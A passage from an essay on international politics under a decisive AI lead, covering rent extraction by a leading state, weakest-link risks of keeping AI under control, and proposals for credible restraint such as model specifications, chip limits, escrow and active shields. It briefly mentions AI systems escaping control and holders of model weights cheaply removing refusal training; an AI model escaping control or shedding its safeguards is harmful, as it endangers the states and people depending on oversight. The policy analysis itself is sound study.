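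Research and advice may become very cheap long before clinics, sea walls or soldiers do. A leader might then give the world the design of a vaccine but leave poor countries to make and deliver the vaccine themselves.

The low stake applies to goods that mostly help foreigners, such as a malaria vaccine. The leader has a much bigger stake in goods it uses itself. If it produced 70 percent of world output, it would gain at least 70 percent of the benefit from a good such as preventing a pandemic that threatened every economy equally. At a cost of 1, it would supply 49 units out of self-interest, and others would benefit too. A decisive lead could therefore improve protection against shared dangers while poorer countries' own problems got less attention.

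In the last row of the table, the leader keeps only 2.5 while everyone else has 95. The leader has enough reason to supply the good, but also much more to gain by charging for it.

### What the leader could charge

In the earlier example, a hegemon could charge a country up to 30 for access worth 100 because the best alternative was worth 70. If that alternative is a rival AI system that falls far enough behind to be worth only 10, the hegemon could charge up to 90, and the country may keep only 10 instead of 70.

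In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues (2026) call the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". They expect the United States to restrict access most when the premium is large and progress is fast, partly because the best models would then also be the most dangerous weapons. A customer without access might be unable to go on as before, because an old model that protects a bank well enough today may be nearly worthless against attackers who use a new one.

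Weaker states can bargain better if the leader needs something from them. Suppose a country gains 90 from access, and the two sides always split their joint gain equally, so the country pays 45. If it also supplies a machine worth 40 to the leader, the joint gain is 130 and each side gets 65, so the country pays only 25. Winter-Levy and colleagues therefore advise middle powers to find a chokepoint in the AI supply chain, which they think is useful in almost every future. The Netherlands has one in ASML, whose machines make the most advanced chips. But a chokepoint lasts only until the leader can copy it, and a state with a decisive lead might have its AI work out how to build the machine.

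AI that runs on the supplier's computers is unusually easy to withhold. A country that loses its oil supplier can use its reserves for a while, and chips it has already bought keep working, but it loses remote AI as soon as the supplier closes its account. In June 2026, according to Winter-Levy and colleagues, the American government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government also kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions, but other countries now know that it can impose them, and that being a paying customer or an ally may not protect their access.

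Nobody can take back a published recipe for a cure or method for keeping AI systems under control. But the leader can choose to sell finished doses instead of publishing the recipe, and offer to run safety checks itself instead of explaining the method. A leader that wants to collect rents will prefer these options. It has more reason to publish when it would suffer if others lacked the cure or the safety method.

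### Goods that fail at the weakest participant

One laboratory can discover a cure for everybody, but no country can eradicate a disease alone, because the disease can return from any place that still has it. Economists call eradication a weakest-link good, since everyone's protection depends on whoever does least. Keeping dangerous AI under control may be another example. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that loses control of its AI endangers all the others.

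Suppose ten countries have dangerous systems, and each has a 99 percent chance of getting through the year without a disaster. The chance that all ten do is about 90 percent. If nine of them, including the leader, become perfectly safe but the tenth slips to 80 percent, everyone's chance of a year without a disaster falls to 80 percent. The leader can then reduce the remaining risk only by improving the tenth country's precautions.

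An AI disaster in another country could also harm the leader, which gives it a selfish reason to share safety methods even with countries that can offer nothing in return. It also gives careless countries some bargaining power, because they can ask for money to be careful. But the leader may find it cheaper to force them to shut down their systems than to pay them, and a decisive lead would make force much easier to use. Such nonproliferation would be a public good if it prevented a disaster, but it would also protect the leader's monopoly, and other countries could find it very hard to tell which purpose a particular ban served.

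More than 70 percent of the Council's respondents thought a serious AI accident would lead to more coherent rules. They may be right, but the strongest state could still write those rules for the others.

### Without a rival, and without a deadline

A decisive lead would remove the rival that gives a hegemon reason to enrich its allies and gives weaker states another power to turn to. It would also remove Gowa's reason for restricting trade with adversaries, since a leader that nobody could resist could let everyone prosper.

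That holds only if the lead is secure. If other countries could still catch up by copying, the leader would have to worry about growth everywhere, including among its allies. The allies would also have reason to worry, because a country that helps the leader exclude China might be excluded next. Forethought imagines a world economy of a hundred equal participants, in which 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. A group of 26 within the bloc could then do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought does not think this risk would necessarily stop the bloc, since a shared ideology could hold it together and a single country could prevent its own regions from breaking away.

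A leader that expects its advantage to last only months has reason to extract rents quickly or to make its lead permanent. Forethought suggests that it might claim the resources of space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A leader that already believes its lead is permanent can be patient, but it also has less reason to preserve rules, as in the model by Carvalho and colleagues.

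Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, wants the United States to offer its adversaries a deal once it is clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept limits on their own AI. The offer makes sense while adversaries can still sabotage American data centres or start a war. Once they can't, the United States would have much less reason to keep its promises, unless it had found a way to bind itself.

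### Who would control the systems?

When we call a state the AI leader, we assume that its government controls the AI, and it is not yet clear that the US government does. American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, according to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, while the government budgeted about $3.3 billion for nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Three-quarters of the Council's respondents expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over states.

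The US government and Anthropic clashed in early 2026, when the Pentagon asked to use the company's Claude models for any lawful military purpose and the company refused to remove its safeguards. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk. Fried notes in *Who Governs the Machine?* that the government had never before applied this label to an American company. Anthropic could refuse a contract, but in June the government still had the power to cut off its foreign customers.

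A company should be more willing than a state to sell abroad, because it can profit from a customer in Brazil as easily as from one in Ohio and has no military reason to fear Brazil's growth. Competition between companies would also keep prices down. Forethought expects German manufacturers to keep most of the gains from American AI if several American companies compete for their business, but to lose most of them if there is only one supplier. The United States could therefore have a decisive lead while its companies collected very little rent, until the government told them to act together or one of them drove out the rest.

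Forethought thinks one company could conceivably outgrow the whole world, though this is unlikely. The company would need more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the roughly $400 trillion held by everyone else. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled that every month, it would pass them in nine months. If it doubled once a year, which was Forethought's original estimate for the period just after human-level AI, it would take almost nine years, and rivals and governments would have plenty of time to react. Forethought now thinks faster doubling is more plausible.

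Foreigners would worry most if a small group seized the leading state's government. The group could replace officials and soldiers who might refuse its orders with obedient AI systems, and it could block sales that make the country richer but help others catch up. Its members would bear very little of the harm they did to the national economy, let alone to other countries. The country's citizens would then be in much the same position as foreigners, with no vote that counted and little that their rulers needed.

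## Could a state with such a lead bind itself to restraint?

Once a state had a decisive lead, other countries could do little to stop it from exploiting them. Their best protection might be a promise that the state had made earlier and could no longer break.

States that win major wars face a similar choice about how to use their sudden power. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) compares the settlements after the great wars from 1648 to 1945. He thinks the winner can dominate the other states, go home and leave them to their disputes, or build an order they will accept. To build that order, it must convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. It does this by joining institutions that limit its freedom, and in return the others commit to rules that suit it.

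Suppose the winner expects to stay dominant for ten years. It could extract 30 a year from the others during that time and nothing afterwards, for a total of 300. Or it could agree to rules that bring it 15 a year, which would yield more in total if they lasted more than twenty years. The weaker states gain because they pay 15 instead of 30. They could also refuse and negotiate better terms after the winner declines, but they would pay 30 a year in the meantime.

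Ikenberry compares an order of this kind to a constitution, because it limits what a state can do with a temporary advantage. The losers of an election accept the result partly because they know they will not lose everything and may win next time. He expects democracies to commit to restraint more credibly, since institutions that link democracies are harder to undo. Foreign governments can also follow debates in an open political system and lobby the participants.

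Ikenberry's main example is the United States. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the Bretton Woods institutions, the United Nations and NATO. It tried to bind the other members more tightly than itself but accepted some limits. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States was further ahead of its nearest rival than any leading state had been for three centuries, yet its allies did not combine against it. He also thinks western institutions help explain why Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO, because the institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness.

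Ikenberry argues that a larger gap in power makes this bargain easier, since the strong state can more easily give up short-term gains and the weak ones have more to fear. But a leader that expects never to decline has less reason to accept limits, as in the model by Carvalho and colleagues. It would force the others to pay and collect 30 a year, rather than accept limits and get 15, unless using force cost it more than 15 a year, and advanced AI could make that cost much lower.

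### The realist reply

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, doubt that institutions restrain a strong state when it matters. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) called Ikenberry's book a "hugely successful first step" but was sceptical that bodies such as NATO and the World Trade Organization effectively limit a hegemon's power. Glaser (2019) argues that a powerful state cannot bind itself when the stakes are high enough. If they are right, the United States kept to its rules after 1945 because doing so required little sacrifice and it wanted strong allies anyway.

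In an exchange with Nau and Schweller about the review, Robert Jervis replied that institutions can change both the people who work with them and those people's incentives. He said habit is one way this happens, but conceded that it is not a strong force when vital interests are at stake.

The evidence partly supports both sides. Many realists expected the western alliances to weaken after the Cold War, but for a long time the alliances held. Trade rules, however, did not prevent the American tariffs of 2025, and court rulings have not lowered them much. Institutions made it slower and more awkward for a determined government to get its way. That is often enough in ordinary disputes, but the stakes would be far higher with a decisive AI lead than with a tariff.

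Glaser also objects that the concept of a liberal order focuses on relations among its members. China has the most to fear from an American AI lead but belongs to none of the American alliances, so the United States would need some other way to reassure it.

### A promise not to destroy rivals

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that restraint is in America's own interest because a nuclear-armed rival that expects to be trampled may start a war while it still can, even if its fears are mistaken. For much the same reason, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

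They describe two ways the United States could bind itself. It could send costly signals, accepting costs that either reveal its intentions or make trampling unprofitable. It could also offer what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling very difficult or impossible, whatever a later government wanted.

The basic problem with costly signals is simple. Suppose the United States promises not to attack a rival and would lose 20 in trade and reputation if it broke the promise. If an attack would gain it 10, it would end up 10 worse off, so the rival can believe the promise. If AI raises the gain to 200, the United States would come out 180 ahead, and the same promise is worthless. In Patell and Guest's model, the promise is credible only if:

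penalty for breaking the promise ≥ gain from breaking it

A penalty of at least 200 would restrain both aggressive and peaceful governments, so the rival would not need to know which kind it faced. But a decisive lead both raises the gain from breaking a promise and shrinks the penalty. A state that has outgrown the world economy has little to fear from a boycott, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

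The United States cannot show good faith just by spending a lot of money. Suppose a war would cost it 50, and an aggressive government would value dominance at 200. A peaceful government would pay up to 50 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 250, because it would avoid the war and dominate as well. An aggressive government will therefore pay any price that a peaceful one would, so the rival learns nothing from the payment. Only a cost that depends on how the United States later behaves can help.

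Patell and Guest's other obstacle is that the people in power, or their aims, may change. A rival might trust the current president and still worry about the next one, or about what overwhelming power would do to either of them. In their model, the rival holds back from war only if:

chance that the leader turns aggressive ≤ rival's cost of war / rival's loss if trampled

If the rival would lose 50 by going to war and 500 by being trampled, war becomes the better choice once the risk of being trampled exceeds 10 percent. Suppose each presidential election has a 5 percent chance of bringing an aggressive government to power. The chance that at least one does so is just under 10 percent over two elections and about 14 percent over three. Regular elections make a democracy's promises less reliable in this respect, a drawback that has to be weighed against Ikenberry's argument about democracies.

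### Talks, written limits and hardware

Patell and Guest's first set of proposals would not need major technical breakthroughs. They think no single one would be enough, but several together might be.

Diplomacy is the easiest option. Regular talks would give a rival some evidence of American aims and draw attention to shared benefits, such as cures for diseases. They would also let the United States renew its assurances when its government changed, and find out whether anyone believed them. But private assurances are easy to give, so an aggressive government would give them too. Talks are therefore mainly useful for preparing stronger commitments.

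The United States could also have respect for other countries' sovereignty written into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how they want their AI systems to behave. A system that followed such a rule would refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. The rule would be easy to adopt and would have some value as a statement of intent, but it would be a weak guarantee, because developers cannot yet make a system refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse. The government also showed in its dispute with Anthropic that it dislikes limits of this kind. Autonomous weapons were one of the points of disagreement (Foreign Policy, 2026). A Chinese official who followed that dispute would have little faith in a model specification.

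Limits built into chips would be harder to remove. They might stop anyone from using the chips to build AI with particularly threatening abilities, such as designing cyberattacks. The technology may take several more years to develop, though. A deeper difficulty is that an AI system good at science in general can help invent a weapon even if nobody trained it for weapons work. Blocking everything that might contribute to a weapon would block a lot of useful research.

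Both kinds of limit would also have to survive when one AI system helps build the next. A system could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same limits, but Patell and Guest warn that this would make mistakes in the original rules very hard to correct. Someone could use the same method to lock in bad principles.

Rivals would then have to verify that the systems they can see are safe and that no others are hidden, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Spying could help. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that American AI projects probably lack the security to stop China from following their technical progress. But it is much easier for a spy to confirm that a laboratory has built something than to confirm that no secret laboratory exists.

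### Rules inside the government

Laws and procedures are more familiar, and rivals can read many of them. The United States could appoint military leaders with a record of caution, log every removal of a model's safeguards, and let only a few people use a model without them. It could also change the rules for special access programmes, which protect its most secret weapons. The defence secretary can currently restrict information about some of these programmes to a handful of members of Congress, and a new rule could forbid that for weapons developed with AI. But a rival might conclude from such a rule that these weapons were coming.

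Congress could also take back some control over the use of force. American presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without its prior approval. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president at least to consult Congress before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The wording would matter a great deal. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

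Covert action is a larger gap. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit reports on a covert operation to eight congressional leaders and keep renewing that limit, so most of Congress might never hear of the operation. Patell and Guest would tighten these rules too.

These are the most practical of the proposals, and they would force a president who wanted to trample a rival to deceive or defy more people. But a later Congress could repeal them, and Congress might not object when consulted. They protect better against one reckless president than against a government with broad support for using its lead.

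### Hostages and locks

Patell and Guest also discuss three speculative measures that would bind the United States more tightly. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, and that it is far from obvious that it should.

In an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. AI chips might work well as the deposit, because the United States could keep them in a country it did not control and still use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The American chips now going to the Gulf would be a poor deposit, since the host governments depend on American goodwill.

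The deposit has to stay larger than the gain from breaking the promise, which brings back the original problem. Chips worth 300 today might be worth 30 once AI made chips abundant, and they would no longer deter an attack that gained 200. The United States could add to the deposit as its economy grew, or include things that AI cannot make more of, such as prized historical objects. If it got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. It might also take the assets back by force, although it would have to attack the host and the rival at once.

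Active shields, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. States already put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized use, but those locks restrain individuals and leave the government free to fire. Active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal and the rival was sure that nobody could remove the locks. The United States might also feed its own weapons false signs of an attack, and an enemy might hide a real attack from them. A simpler lock that disables a missile when it enters a particular country's airspace would be harder to fool, because it depends only on the missile's location.

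Automatic degradation would punish an American first strike by shutting down important American assets, for instance by cutting the power to military data centres. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would similarly return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A false alarm could trigger the shutdown, and an enemy might cause one deliberately. A way to cancel the shutdown would reduce that danger, but an aggressive American government could also use it to escape the punishment.

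### Why uncertainty helps

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hardest to make credible when a rival is sure that the United States will get a decisive lead and would want to trample the rival. They think credible restraint is much more feasible when the rival has realistic doubts.

The earlier figures show why. The rival goes to war if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 10 percent. Suppose it believes there is a 40 percent chance that the United States would use a decisive lead to trample it. If it is certain that the United States will get such a lead, American reassurance has to lower that estimate to 10 percent. If it thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that such a lead is possible, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would get it if it is, reassurance only has to lower the estimate to 25 percent. A rival that expects to catch up within a few years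 also needs the promise to last only that long.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, Sarah Kreps questions whether uncertainty is so helpful. She thinks a long period in which neither side knows what the other has would invite miscalculation, and that faster and more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because he thinks speed is dangerous and encourages developers to cut corners. A rival should be calmer if it doubts that a decisive lead is possible, but it should be alarmed if it doesn't know what the United States is hiding, so openness about actual systems would probably help more than vagueness.

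In the same collection, Karl Mueller lists three ways to avert an attack on an AI programme: defending it, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance and rewards. He stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control can work, because military and civilian AI are so hard to tell apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military systems recognizable, for example by running them on distinct hardware. This would make some of the dominant state's promises easier to check, though it would not restrain that state directly.

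*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr, February 2026), another RAND paper, proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Mazarr accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he relies mainly on resilience, which includes dispersing data centres, protecting infrastructure and keeping the ability to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

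Resilience can make a weak promise credible by reducing the gain from breaking it. If a rival protects itself so well that an attack would gain the United States 15 instead of 200, a penalty of 20 is again enough to deter the attack. Both papers mainly advise the United States to protect itself, but China could take the same steps. An American government that wanted China to trust it would have to accept those protections.

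Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could take control. Rivals could then watch how the United States used each small advantage. That would be useful evidence, though an aggressive government could behave well until its advantage was large enough. Root (2026) uses game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* to show that shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that escapes control, could give rivals a reason to cooperate. Those dangers also limit what any promise can achieve, because the United States' good intentions would not protect China if it lost control of its own AI.

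CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026) also makes a case for "restraint", but uses the word to mean fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy. It argues that China's progress in AI matters only if that progress threatens the security of the United States itself. A less interventionist America might seem less threatening, but any later government could reverse the policy.

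### Survival and fair terms

The restraint Patell and Guest propose covers only threats to a country's survival. The leading state could keep that promise and still charge every country as much as it could for AI. They warn that rivals might use negotiations about restraint to make less reasonable demands, and they want commitments limited to matters such as sovereignty.

The leader also has less reason to promise fair terms than to promise not to destroy another country. It would promise not to destroy China because China could start a terrible war. Brazil cannot threaten such a war, and even China could hardly threaten one over the price of AI. A country that wants a guarantee of fair terms would have to get it while the leader still needs that country's market, machines or political support.

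The military safeguards would not help such a country. A state whose weapons cannot strike first can still close a customer's account. Cheating on price or service is also harder to prove than an attack, because a supplier can raise its charges, slow its service or delay a new model and blame costs or safety.

Penalties might work better here than they do against conquest, because the leader gains much less from exploiting one customer than from dominating the world. A supplier could leave a deposit abroad that it forfeits if it cuts off access without an agreed reason. Clayton and colleagues' idea that a hegemon can profit by limiting its charges also applies, but only while customers could still build alternatives.

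The leader could also give customers the weights of an older model, which it cannot take back. In the earlier example, it could charge a country up to 90 for access worth 100, because the country's best alternative was worth 10. If the country instead has an older model worth 60, and its own chips to run it, the leader can charge at most 40. But if newer threats reduce the older model's value to 20 as it ages, the leader can charge up to 80, so the country would also need a guarantee of regular updates.

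A promise to share the profits of AI is harder to secure than a promise not to attack, because the leader has to keep paying for as long as the promise lasts. The leader could give other countries shares in its AI companies, but those companies would still be on its territory, where a later government could tax away the dividends or seize the shares.
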